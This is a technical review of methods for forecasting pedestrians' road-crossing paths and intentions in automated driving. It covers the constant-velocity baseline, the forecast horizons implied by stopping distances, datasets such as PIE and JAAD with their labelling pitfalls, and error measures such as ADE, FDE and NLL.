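# Forecasting pedestrians' road-crossing paths from posture and social cues in automated driving

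## What must be forecast, and how far ahead

Pedestrian path forecasting estimates where people near a road will be over the next few seconds. An automated vehicle needs these estimates because a car takes time and distance to stop, so its software has to decide about braking before a person steps into the lane. Forecasts are usually based on where the person has just been. That is nearly enough for someone walking steadily along a pavement, but it is almost no help with someone standing at the kerb, because a person about to cross and a person waiting for a friend have both been standing still. Researchers therefore also use posture and social cues. Posture is the arrangement of the body and the direction in which the body and head face. Social cues are signs of how a person relates to others, such as walking with a companion, looking at a driver or hesitating before an approaching car.

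### From sensor to brake

The software in most automated vehicles works as a chain of steps. Detection finds people in camera images or in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser pulses. Tracking links each person's detections into a path, forecasting extends that path into the future, and planning chooses the vehicle's own path and speed. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, a review of camera methods by Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), adds a layer that interprets intent using road geometry and traffic signals.

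Errors at one stage of this chain affect the stages that follow. Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, replayed more than four hours of sensor data from a car in Tartu, Estonia, through a complete open-source driving system. Their forecasters received new paths every 0.4 seconds and had to finish before the next batch. Detection and tracking errors made the recorded paths unsuitable for training, so the team had to use forecasters that others had trained elsewhere. Some pedestrians also first appeared very close to the car, too late to provide the 3.2 seconds of history that the forecasters took as input. The chain is also a loop, because a car that slows down changes what the pedestrian does next.

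In *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023), the forecaster receives a person's past positions over an observation window, the past 3D positions of the body's joints (keypoints), and a description of the surroundings (lanes, traffic signs and the recent paths of other road users). It returns a label for whether the person is currently crossing and several candidate paths up to a horizon, the furthest moment the forecast covers.

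### Wanting to cross, crossing, and walking a path

Suppose a woman walks up to the kerb because she wants to reach a shop on the other side, but cars keep coming. She waits ten seconds, gives up and walks on along the pavement. Her crossing intention, the wish to cross, lasted from before she reached the kerb until she gave up. A crossing prediction is a yes or no, or a probability, for whether she will cross in front of the vehicle, and here the right answer was no. A trajectory forecast lists her positions at successive moments as she slows to the kerb, stands there and moves off parallel to the road. A car that correctly detected her intention and stopped would have stopped for someone who was not going to step out, although she might well have crossed once it had stopped.

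Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, found that most papers announcing "intention prediction" in fact predict the action. They define intention as a state of mind that nobody can observe directly. In PIE, a widely used set of dashboard-camera recordings, the intention label is therefore an average of the judgments of human viewers, who watched clips and decided whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. The action label records whether the person crossed in front of the car. Of 1,834 pedestrians, 1,285 (70%) fell into the top third of the intention scale, while only 499 of the 1,781 in the action task (28%) crossed in front of the car. Part of the gap arises because viewers counted a wish to cross the street anywhere, in front of the car or not.

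People can also enter the road without intending to cross it. *Learning Pedestrian Actions to Ensure Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives the example of a person at a bus stop who steps onto the road to look for the bus. A forecaster that uses only the person's path might report a crossing. For the approaching car, the person's presence in the lane matters more than their motive.

A planner needs places and times, which only the trajectory forecast supplies. Intention and crossing prediction can still help to produce it.

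### In the picture or on the map

A pedestrian's position can be measured in the image plane or in the bird's-eye view. In the image plane, the pedestrian is a rectangle in the camera picture, with a position, width and height in pixels. In the bird's-eye view, the pedestrian is a point on a map seen from above, with coordinates in metres.

The trouble with the image plane is that the camera rides on the car. As Peng, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *TrajMamba*, put it, apparent motion in the picture combines the pedestrian's motion with that of the vehicle. A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. A person's sideways position in the picture is roughly f·X/Z, where X is the distance to the side of the camera's axis, Z the distance ahead, and f a constant of the camera, here 1,000 pixels. Take a person standing 3 m to the side and 30 m ahead of a car that drives straight at 50 km/h.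 The image position is 100 pixels from the centre. One second later the car has covered 13.9 m and the position is 186 pixels, though the person has not moved. Now let the person walk towards the car's line at 1.4 m/s. After one second both X and Z have shrunk in the same proportion, and the image position is still 100 pixels. The pedestrian who seems to slide away is safe, and the one who seems to stay put is on a collision course. (The rectangle grows in both cases, which gives some warning.)

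Rasouli (2023), in *A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model*, sorted the PIE recordings by the speed of the ego vehicle, which carries the camera. BiTraP, a forecaster that receives no data on the vehicle's motion, had about ten times as much error above 30 km/h as at standstill, after correction for the pedestrian's size in the image. The increase was sevenfold for PedFormer, which receives the vehicle's speed and turning rate. BiTraP's corrected error was also about ten times as high when the vehicle turned as when it drove straight.

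*Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (Herman, Wagner and colleagues, 2020), a study from the engineering company Bosch on what a planner requires of a forecast, uses the bird's-eye view because planners usually work in it. Producing this view requires extra equipment. The team matched camera detections with lidar points to obtain distances, compensated for the car's motion, and projected the result onto the ground. Any error in distance or in the car's position then becomes an error in metres on the map.

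### The constant-velocity forecast

The simplest forecast assumes that people keep doing what they are doing. If p(t) is the pedestrian's position on the map now and v the present velocity, the position after a further time τ is

p(t + τ) = p(t) + v·τ

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, calculated v from the last two observed positions, with no smoothing. This makes the method sensitive to noise. With positions 0.4 seconds apart, a 5 cm error in the last step grows to 60 cm after twelve steps. Even so, on ETH and UCY, recordings of people on campuses and in walking zones, the method's predictions missed the true position by 0.39 m on average over 4.8 seconds and by 0.83 m at the end, compared with 0.44 m and 0.91 m for the best neural network that also gave a single path.

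Later comparisons mostly support this for single forecasts. *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving* (Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp, 2023) tested five networks on the same recordings, four of them newer than Schöller's study, and none beat constant velocity. In Tartu, Zabolotnii and colleagues measured an average error of 1.61 m for constant velocity and between 1.75 m and 2.59 m for four networks, although these had never trained on data from that car. Networks can do better when trained on traffic. *Snapshot* (Uhlemann, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on Argoverse 2, a large collection of urban driving scenes, and its error over six seconds was 0.57 m, against 0.79 m for constant velocity. Without its street map, the network's error rose to 0.65 m, which was still well below that of constant velocity.

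Constant velocity owes its good average to the fact that people seldom change what they are doing. It fails when they do, and near a road those are the moments that matter:

- **Starting.** A person at the kerb has zero velocity, so the forecast keeps them there for ever. If they set off now at 1.4 m/s, they will be 3.9 m away after 2.8 seconds, past the middle of a typical lane.
- **Stopping.** A person who walks towards the road and halts at the kerb appears in the forecast as someone who walks straight out, and the car may brake for nothing.
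- **Turning.** A person who turns from the pavement towards a crossing stays on the old heading in the forecast. After a right-angle turn at the same speed the error reaches 5.5 m in 2.8 seconds.

In one scene, Schöller and colleagues got their worst result for a pedestrian who turned sharply, and they concluded that past motion could not have revealed the turn. Uhlemann and colleagues found that every method they tested, neural or not, failed in their example of people switching between standing and walking. Such switches make up only about 5% of the test sequences that Rasouli sorted by walking and standing, so they barely affect an average over all sequences. His comparison also shows that starting is harder to predict than stopping. PedFormer's squared pixel error was almost four times as large when a standing person began to walk as when a walking person stopped, and about twice as large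 after correction for size. According to Rasouli, this is because people slow down before they stop, whereas a standing person's past positions give no sign that they will start walking.

Early signs of a change in motion have to come from something other than past motion, which is the argument for using posture and social cues. *Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields*, a 2019 paper on starting and stopping at the kerb, aimed to detect the change before any visible change in motion. Some evidence suggests that the body gives such early signs. In *EgoTraj* (2026), a dataset from people who wore cameras while walking, gaze moved towards the new direction one to two seconds before a turn, while a constant-velocity forecast continued along the old heading. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*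 (2026) shows an example in which posture allowed a network to anticipate a change of heading that positions did not yet reveal, although such forecasts could still get the side of the turn wrong. Both findings are illustrations and do not measure how often these signs are present.

Some forecasting methods still use constant velocity. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses the formula directly in a robot's planner for people on straight paths. Peng and colleagues apply a version of it to bounding boxes in the image and train their network to predict only the correction to the result.

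### How many seconds are enough

The horizon follows from how a car stops. A car at speed v covers v·d during a delay d, while its software and brakes respond, and then v²/(2a) while braking at a constant rate a. Dividing the sum by v gives the time in which the car would cover the same distance without braking:

time needed = d + v/(2a)

If the pedestrian will be in the lane when an unbraked car would arrive, the forecast must show it at least this far ahead for the car to stop short. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, hard braking at 6 m/s² and gentle braking at 3 m/s², the figures are these:

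| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Time at unchanged speed | Time until standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6 m/s² | 10 m | 1.2 s | 1.9 s |
| 30 km/h | 3 m/s² | 16 m | 1.9 s | 3.3 s |
| 50 km/h | 6 m/s² | 23 m | 1.7 s | 2.8 s |
| 50 km/h | 3 m/s² | 39 m | 2.8 s | 5.1 s |

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car needs a forecast of 1.7 seconds to make an emergency stop and 2.8 seconds to make a comfortable one, with no margin in either case. The last column matters when the planner slows the car instead of stopping it. The planner must then predict whether the pedestrian will have left the lane by the time the car arrives, which can be well over three seconds later.

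Herman and colleagues reached a similar figure by watching human drivers. In 2,238 crossings in front of an approaching car, they recorded the smallest time gap (the car's distance divided by its speed) while the pedestrian was in the car's path. The median was 2.84 seconds, and only about a quarter of the gaps fell below 2 seconds. Drivers get these gaps by acting early. In one case, the driver began to brake 1.1 seconds before the pedestrian entered the car's path, and the gap stayed above 2 seconds, whereas at unchanged speed it would have shrunk to half a second. The data come from one region of southern Germany, and hired actors, free to choose their own routes, made about 40% of the road crossings in the full dataset. The median is therefore more useful as a design guide than as a constant of human behaviour.

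The Bosch team derived its requirements from this. Emergency braking systems look one to two seconds ahead, usually with simple motion formulas. Automated driving needs at least three seconds, and more if the car is to slow down as smoothly as a person would. The forecast should be a probability distribution over positions, so that the planner can weigh a small chance of crossing against the drawbacks of braking. The forecast can be less accurate further ahead, because the car would brake only lightly at first and would have time to correct a mistake. The team accepts false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases one second ahead and in 15% four seconds ahead.

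Many image-plane studies forecast less than three seconds ahead. Peng and colleagues, like Rasouli, forecast at most 1.5 seconds ahead from half a second of video. The common bird's-eye benchmarks use forecast horizons of 4.8 to 8 seconds.

How much extra cues help also depends on the forecast horizon. Herman and colleagues compared a network that received only past motion with one that also received a street map, the distance to the car, and the direction of head and body. At the accepted false-alarm rates, the first network predicted 96.1% of the cases in which a pedestrian would be in the zone the car should keep clear one second later, and the second predicted 98.5%. At four seconds, the figures were 82.6% and 93.3%. Most of the long-range gain came from the map. Head and body direction helped at one and two seconds, but at three and four they added nothing statistically significant once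 the network had the map. This may be due as much to the data as to posture, since only 7,175 of the 42,551 training paths had labels for head and body direction.

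## Choosing recordings and labels

Researchers can measure how useful a cue is only on recordings that show it, and several well-known public datasets have no posture labels. The choice of recordings also determines what counts as a crossing and how far ahead a model can forecast.

### The main datasets

Much of the work in the image plane uses two datasets from York University in Toronto. *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) has short clips of drivers and pedestrians responding to each other. *PIE* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues, 2019) contains recordings of long, continuous drives, with labels for every pedestrian near the road who might interact with the car.

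Four other datasets in the table below also consist of video from inside a car. *PSI* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2021) drew 196 encounters at random from more than 3,000 found in a year of everyday driving by 110 private cars. In each encounter, the car and pedestrian would have collided had both kept their speed and direction. *TITAN* (Malla, Dariush and Choi, 2020) labelled what pedestrians were doing in Tokyo traffic. *On-Board Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Behavioral Features* (Czech, Braun and colleagues, 2022) built ECP-Intention from European recordings, which were still unpublished at the time. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) presented the newest dataset, IDD-PeD, which shows dense Indian traffic.

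The last three datasets give positions in metres. Pedestrians and Cyclists in Road Traffic, the German dataset used in *Pose and Semantic Map Based Probabilistic Forecast of Vulnerable Road Users' Trajectories* (2021), pairs real paths with 3D keypoints. Saadatnejad, Gao and colleagues (2023) used it in *Social-Transmotion* alongside JRDB, which shows real indoor and outdoor scenes, and JTA, which is computer-generated.

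| Dataset | Place | View and sensors | Size | Labels | Posture data | Window → horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | Mostly Kremenchuk, Ukraine; some North America | Car camera | 346 clips; 686 people with behaviour labels | Actions, gaze, responses to the car | None | 0.5 s → 1.5 s |
| PIE | Toronto, by day | Car camera; speed, heading, GPS | 6 hours; 1,842 people | Intention score, actions | None | 0.5 s → 1.5 s |
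| PSI | Everyday routes of 110 drivers | Car camera; speed, GPS | 196 clips of 15 s | Intention in every frame, with reasons | 2D keypoints, by hand | 0.5 s → 1.5 s |
| TITAN | Tokyo | Car camera; vehicle motion | 700 clips; 75,262 labelled frames | Actions, including crossing and jaywalking | None | – |
| IDD-PeD | Urban India, day and night | Car camera; speed, acceleration, GPS | About 5,000 people | Actions, location, interaction with the car | 2D keypoints, from a network | 0.5 s → 1.5 s |
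| ECP-Intention | 27 European cities | Car camera; speed, turning rate | 227 clips; 6,344 tracks | Boxes and tracks | Body and head direction, by hand | 0.6 s → 1.6 s |
| Pedestrians and Cyclists in Road Traffic | Aschaffenburg, Germany | Moving vehicle; metres | 2,351 pedestrian paths | Waiting, starting, moving, stopping | 3D keypoints | 1 s → 2.5 s |
| JRDB | Indoor and outdoor scenes | Metres, with 2D boxes | – | Paths | None in Saadatnejad's tests | 9 positions, 0.4 s apart → 4.8 s |
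| JTA | Computer-generated | Simulated; metres | 512 clips | Paths | 3D keypoints | 9 positions, 0.4 s apart → 4.8 s |

The Waymo Open Dataset is another large source of driving scenes. Waymo, a self-driving car company, designed it mainly for perception and planning, and Bokkasam and colleagues point out that it lacks detailed labels for pedestrians' actions.

Published dataset sizes need checking against the makers' own figures. JAAD has 346 clips according to its download page, York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset*, and the clips per camera in Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), *Are They Going to Cross*, add up to the same number. The 2016 paper also gives 346, but its list of locations adds up to 357. Ghiya, AlShami and Kalita (2025), in *SGNetPose+*, give 246, which is probably a slip. Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing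 Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, count 110 videos in PSI's first release and 204 in its second. *GPRAR* (2021) lists 395,770 "persons" for TITAN. These are almost certainly boxes drawn around people in each frame, since Bokkasam and colleagues put the number of pedestrians at 8,600. The number of different people is the safest basis for comparing datasets.

The German dataset is the only one in the table that gives posture in real traffic, measured in metres. Getting keypoints for JAAD or PIE requires a pose estimator, a network that finds the joints in the image, and it often fails. When Ghiya and colleagues kept only the samples that had a skeleton, 119 of 395 batches remained from JAAD and 828 of 1,071 from PIE. They attribute the losses to the poor quality of some bounding boxes. The remaining pedestrians are probably nearer and more fully visible,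 so a gain from posture on this subset may not hold for everyone else.

### What people did and what they seemed to want

Behaviour labels describe what can be seen in the video. JAAD's annotators marked when a person walked or stood, whether they looked at the approaching car for more than a second or only glanced, and how they responded to it, for instance by slowing down, nodding or gesturing. The video also shows whether the person crossed, but not whether they wanted to.

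For PIE, Rasouli and colleagues therefore asked other people to judge each pedestrian's intention. They cut a clip of about three seconds for each of the 1,842 pedestrians, normally ending 1.5 to 3 seconds before the possible crossing, and marked the pedestrian with an arrow. Viewers answered "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale. Five people in the laboratory watched every clip, and online workers in Canada and the United States gave ten more answers per clip. To train its own network, the team rounded the average answer to yes or no.

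The team reports very high agreement, with intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency between raters, where 1 is perfect) of 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. Both figures are for ratings averaged across viewers, and a single viewer's ratings are less reliable. Fourteen of the 15 viewers chose the same point on the scale in only about 17% of clips. The hardest people to rate were those at the kerb who were busy with a phone or a companion, and those near a bus stop beside a crossing. A network trained on rounded labels gets no information about this uncertainty.

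By the paper's count, 512 pedestrians wanted to cross and did so in front of the car, 898 wanted to but did not, and 430 did not want to. (The figures on the download page, York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset*, are 519, 894 and 429.) Just over a third of the people whom viewers judged willing to cross did so in front of the car, compared with only two of the more than 430 judged unwilling. The label is therefore much better at ruling people out than at identifying those who will cross. A car would have a less reliable signal, because the team's network matched the viewers' label only 79% of the time. Adding the network's estimate of intention to the path forecaster's inputs lowered the squared pixel error over 1.5 seconds by 4%.

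For PSI, Jing and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the pedestrian intends to cross in front of this car before it arrives. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers per clip answered "cross", "not cross" or "not sure" for every frame and gave reasons whenever their answer changed. This question is closer to what a planner needs, but the drivers still disagreed. In more than 30% of the encounters, there was a moment when no answer had the support of even half of them. The dataset keeps every individual answer, so a network can learn from the disagreement. When the team gave disputed cases less weight in training, its network's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.7%.

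PSI's written reasons can also mislead. Ashayer and colleagues extracted cues such as gaze and hesitation from the text descriptions and reached an AUC of 0.94 on the first release. (AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random crosser above a random non-crosser; guessing gives 0.5.) But the annotators wrote those descriptions to explain the same judgements that the network was predicting. A car has no such text, so the score does not show how well a camera-based system would do.

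Behaviour labels are more reliable, but they depend on the driver as well as the pedestrian, since someone who did not cross might have crossed in front of a more cautious driver. This is a limitation for a forecaster whose output will change how the car drives, and adding annotators would not fix it.

### Cutting a recording into samples

Researchers cut each recording into samples, each with an observation window and a future period to forecast. For crossing prediction, they must also choose how long before the crossing the window ends. Bokkasam and colleagues use half a second of video that ends one to two seconds before the person starts to cross. *MulCPred* (2024) uses the last 60 frames of every PIE track. PIE's tracks run until the person leaves the picture, so these frames may show someone already on the road. Both tests are called crossing prediction, but a network may score well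 on the second by recognising a crossing in progress.

The share of crossers depends on which people are counted. Of the 686 people in JAAD with behaviour labels, 495 (72%) cross. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes*, a 2025 survey of such datasets, lists this kind of imbalance among JAAD's weaknesses. JAAD's clips also contain about 2,100 bystanders without behaviour labels, and counting them as non-crossers lowers the share to 18%. A program that always predicts the more common outcome is therefore right 72% of the time on the labelled people alone and 82% of the time when bystanders are included. In PIE, the share of crossers is 28%.

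The PSI dataset contains only potential conflicts, which made up about 3,000, or roughly 4%, of the 70,000 pedestrian encounters it was drawn from. A network trained on such a selection may predict far too many crossings on an ordinary street.

Track length also affects the balance of labels. Suppose one pedestrian waits at the kerb for 12 seconds without crossing, and another waits for 4 seconds and then crosses. If a researcher cuts a two-second sample every quarter of a second, the first wait yields 41 samples and the second yields 9. Half of the pedestrians cross, but only 18% of the samples come from the one who does.

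Neighbouring samples cut in this way are also nearly identical. Czech and colleagues move the window by 7 frames at a time on PIE, so neighbouring 60-frame samples share 53 frames. On ECP-Intention they move it by 2 frames, so neighbours share 43 of 45. At the PIE setting, a track of average length (401 frames) gives 49 samples of one person on one occasion. The German dataset has 50,000 test samples but only 2,351 pedestrian paths, so the average path supplies at least 21 test samples. All samples of one person should therefore go on the same side of the split between training and test data, and statistical certainty should be calculated from the number of people, not the number of samples.

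### Faults to look for

PIE was recorded entirely in downtown Toronto, in daylight and dry weather. JAAD has snow, rain and a few night scenes, but 287 of its clips come from a single Ukrainian city, according to its 2016 paper. Readers can see this narrow coverage in a list of locations and recording times, but not in an average error. The pedestrians are also a selected group. Zhang and colleagues note the lack of labelled data for wheelchair users and other less common road users, and some pedestrians in the German dataset were following instructions about where to walk.

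Sudden starts are rare in most recordings, so a paper that reports only an overall average error is a warning sign, as is a network that barely beats constant velocity. The German dataset labels waiting, starting, moving and stopping separately, so researchers can measure the error for each. Mordan's *Pedestrian Stop and Go Forecasting with Hybrid Feature Fusion* presents TRANS, a dataset of moments when pedestrians stop or set off, drawn partly from JAAD and PIE.

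The car's own motion can make the task too easy. In many PIE frames, the car and its camera stand still. Removing the vehicle's turning rate from the inputs is one way to check for this. If the error hardly changes, the car seldom turned. On ECP-Intention, adding the turning rate cut the squared error at 1.6 seconds by up to 57%. Czech and colleagues supplied the recorded future speed and turning rate as inputs, reasoning that an automated car knows its own plans. In a recording, though, the future speed also shows whether the driver braked for the pedestrian, which is a clue to the path being forecast. On PIE, Rasouli and colleagues' forecaster had a squared error of 559 with estimated intention and speed, and 473 with the true labels and recorded speed.

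Most image-plane studies also give the forecaster hand-drawn bounding boxes. Czech and colleagues do so deliberately, to keep a detector's mistakes out of the comparison. On ECP-Intention, people drew boxes in every fourth frame and the team filled the gaps by linear interpolation, so the observed motion is smoother than a detector's output would be. The phrase "ground truth bounding boxes" in a paper's description of its inputs is a sign that the boxes were hand-drawn.

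An emergency stop from 50 km/h takes 1.7 seconds. The usual prediction horizon is 1.5 seconds for PIE, JAAD, PSI and IDD-PeD, and 1.6 seconds for ECP-Intention, so good results at these horizons cannot show that a car at that speed would stop in time. PIE's horizon is a convention, since its tracks average 13 seconds and could easily support a longer one. JAAD's tracks average four seconds, which is just enough for a three-second horizon. IDD-PeD's median track has about 60 frames, so roughly half of its tracks are too short for a horizon longer than the current one.

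### Less orderly traffic

Most pedestrians in PIE have signals or marked crossings to guide them, and drivers often give way. Encounters away from signals and marked crossings are more frequent in IDD-PeD. Bokkasam and colleagues describe "rolling behaviour", in which people set off, pause and change direction as the traffic moves around them. In one of their examples, the pedestrian gives up and the car drives on, while in a comparable scene from PIE, the car yields and the pedestrian crosses.

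The team tested eight crossing predictors on JAAD, PIE and the Indian dataset IDD-PeD. PCPA, the network that performed best on IDD-PeD, had an AUC of 0.86 on PIE, 0.79 on JAAD and 0.71 on IDD-PeD. MaskPCPA, a variant that also receives a segmented image of the whole scene, matched PCPA on PIE but scored 0.61 on IDD-PeD. A ranking on PIE is therefore a poor guide to which method will work well on other data. Path forecasts were also less accurate on IDD-PeD. For SGNet, the most accurate of four forecasters, the squared pixel error at 1.5 seconds was 88 on PIE and 310 on IDD-PeD, counting only the best of 20 forecast paths.

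Disorderly pedestrians may not account for the whole increase. The recording car in IDD-PeD had a median speed of 30 km/h, and pixel errors grow with the car's speed whatever the pedestrian does. Comparisons within the dataset avoid some of this difficulty:

| Samples in IDD-PeD | SGNet, squared pixel error | PCPA, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Without / with interaction between car and pedestrian | 227 / 581 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
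| With / without a signal or marked crossing | 281 / 329 | 0.66 / 0.72 |
| Without / with occlusion | 289 / 411 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Day / night | 330 / 301 | 0.74 / 0.65 |

Interaction made by far the largest difference to the path forecast. Bokkasam and colleagues attribute this to the sudden movements that interactions provoke, but people who interact with a car are probably also closer to it, so the same step covers more pixels. The absence of signals and crossings had a smaller and less consistent effect. Without them, SGNet forecast paths somewhat less accurately, but PCPA was better at predicting whether people would cross.

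Darkness clearly worsened the predictions of PCPA, which uses the camera image, while SGNet did slightly better at night than by day. SGNet receives only bounding boxes, which human annotators had drawn. On a real car at night, a detector would have to find the pedestrian first.

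## Choosing measures of error

An error measure condenses thousands of forecasts into one number, and two measures can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

### Average and final distance

The commonest measures of a path forecast are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE). If p(t) is the true position at step t, p̂(t) the forecast position and T the number of steps up to the horizon, then

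ADE = (1/T) · Σ |p̂(t) − p(t)|

FDE = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

The bars stand for straight-line distance. Researchers average both measures over all samples.

Suppose a person waits at the kerb for one second and then walks into the road at 1.4 m/s. The table compares two forecasts, with all figures in metres:

| Distance into the road | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | 0 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | – | – |
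| Forecast "stays" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Forecast "walks at once" | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

For this person, "walks at once" is the better forecast on both measures. But suppose that, of 100 people at the kerb, 95 stay there and five cross in this way. A program that always forecasts "stays" misses every crossing, yet its ADE is 0.105 m, because its error is zero for the 95 who stay and 2.1 m for the five who cross. A program that always forecasts "walks at once" has an ADE of 3.4 m.

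ADE also does not reflect the direction of a mistake. If a program forecasts that a person will wait a second and then cross, but the person stays, the error is again 2.1 m. This false alarm raises the average as much as a missed crossing, although the consequences on the road are very different.

FDE measures only the error at the last step. If a forecast has the person stand for three seconds and then run 4.2 m in the fourth, its FDE is zero, even though at three seconds it places the person on the pavement when they are 2.8 m into the road. Both measures also depend on the horizon. The ADE of the "stays" forecast drops from 2.1 m to 0.7 m when the horizon is two seconds instead of four.

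The miss rate counts large errors instead of averaging them. *Relative Position Matters* (2025) uses a common definition, the share of cases in which even the best forecast path ends more than 2 m from the true final position. At four seconds, "stays" misses every crosser, which gives a miss rate of 5%. At two seconds its miss rate is zero, because the crossers are only 1.4 m into the road. A limit of 2 m is therefore too loose for short pedestrian forecasts. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) counts the samples whose ADE or FDE exceeds a chosen limit and reports their mean and median error to show how bad the failures are. It presents the limit as a practical choice, not as a safety standard.

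### Several paths and their probabilities

Many forecasters return k candidate paths, often with a probability for each. The standard measures use only the path that turns out to be closest to the truth:

minADE = the smallest ADE among the k paths

minFDE = the smallest FDE among the k paths

For pedestrians, k is typically 3, 5, 10 or 20, according to the review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025). Adding a path can lower these errors but never raise them, so results for different values of k are not comparable.

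Neither measure uses the probabilities. Suppose a forecaster predicts the same two paths for everyone at the kerb, "stays" and "waits one second, then crosses", and one of them is exactly right for each of the 100 people. The minADE is zero whether the crossing path has a probability of 5% or 95%, even though the forecasts don't distinguish the people who will cross from those who will stay.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does use the probabilities. For a choice between separate paths, it is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to the path the person took. If the right path had 95%, the NLL is 0.05; if it had 5%, the NLL is 3.0. The table applies the measures to all 100 people:

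| Forecast for everyone | ADE of likeliest path, all 100 | ADE of likeliest path, the five crossers | minADE, all 100 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stays", with certainty | 0.105 m | 2.1 m | 0.105 m | Infinite |
| "Walks at once", with certainty | 3.4 m | 1.4 m | 3.4 m | Infinite |
| Both paths, crossing at 5% | 0.105 m | 2.1 m | 0 m | 0.20 |
| Both paths, crossing at 95% | 2.0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 2.85 |

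Only the NLL gives the best score to the forecast whose 5% matches the share of people who cross. (Agreement of this kind between stated probabilities and outcomes is known as calibration.)

For positions on a map, the forecaster supplies a probability density qₜ at each step, and

NLL = −(1/T) · Σ ln qₜ(p(t))

This NLL can be negative because a density can exceed one, and its value depends on the unit of length. It can also become very large when a forecast is confidently wrong, so a few samples may dominate the average. Because it is hard to picture, it is best reported alongside an error in metres.

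Averaging the error over all the paths, which might seem a simpler remedy, discourages a forecaster from showing real uncertainty, whether or not the paths are weighted by probability. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026), a study of drivers, averages the error over 20 forecasts because the best one cannot be identified in advance on the road. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports an ADE weighted by each path's probability alongside minADE. At the kerb, the forecaster that correctly gives crossing a 5% probability has a weighted ADE of 0.20 m, almost twice the 0.105 m of the program that gives it 0%.

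The choice of measure affects conclusions about posture. In *Legs Over Arms*, Le, Song and Xiao (2026) tested forecasts of six paths over four seconds on JRDB. Adding upper-body keypoints improved minADE from 0.39 m to 0.38 m and NLL from 0.86 to 0.82, but raised the ADE of the most likely path from 0.71 m to 0.83 m. A planner that uses only the most likely path would have received worse forecasts.

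All these measures treat each person separately. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) therefore adds a collision rate, the share of forecast paths that collide with another person's forecast path. When each person has several candidate paths, minADE can combine one person's best path with a neighbour's best path even if the two could not happen together. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a variant, minSADE, that evaluates forecasts of the whole scene.

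### Squared pixels

Studies in the image plane usually report squared errors. Rasouli and colleagues used three in their paper on PIE. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared error over the corner coordinates of the bounding box and all forecast steps. CMSE does the same for the centre of the box, and CFMSE uses the centre at the last step only. If c(t) is the true centre and ĉ(t) the forecast centre, then, apart from a constant factor,

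CMSE = (1/T) · Σ |ĉ(t) − c(t)|²

CFMSE = |ĉ(T) − c(T)|²

The same name can refer to different measures. Ghiya and colleagues describe CMSE in their text as the error of the box's top-left corner, and expand the C as "cumulative" in their results. A corner shifts when the box widens, for instance as the legs spread in a stride, so the corner error can differ from the centre error for the same forecast.

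Squaring also makes improvements look larger. When Ghiya and colleagues added posture on JAAD, CFMSE fell from 1,050 to 873, or by 17%. The square roots are 32.4 and 29.5 pixels, so the root-mean-square distance fell by only 9%. The average distance may have changed by a different amount, which can't be calculated from squared errors alone.

Large errors dominate a squared measure, in which one error of 100 pixels counts as much as a hundred of 10 pixels. In the kerb example, the ADE of "stays" is 1.5 times that of "walks at once", but its mean squared error is 3.5 times as large. This extra weight on large errors can be useful, because missed starts produce them. But an error in pixels can also be large just because the person is close. With the camera constant of 1,000 pixels used earlier, a sideways error of half a metre covers 50 pixels at a distance of 10 m and 17 pixels at 30 m, so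 the nearer error counts nine times as much once squared.

Averaging error over the whole forecast horizon can hide changes in how models rank over shorter periods. On the PIE dataset, a linear forecast had a lower MSE than a simple neural network over the first half second (123 against 172), but a higher MSE over 1.5 seconds (1,365 against 911). *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting distance error and collision rate at every half second up to six seconds.

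### Crossing or not crossing

A crossing prediction has four possible outcomes: a hit (the program forecasts a crossing and the person crosses), a miss, a false alarm and a correct "no". The usual measures are

accuracy = (hits + correct "no" answers) / all cases

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The fifth is AUC, which measures how well the program ranks crossers above non-crossers. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still uses these five.

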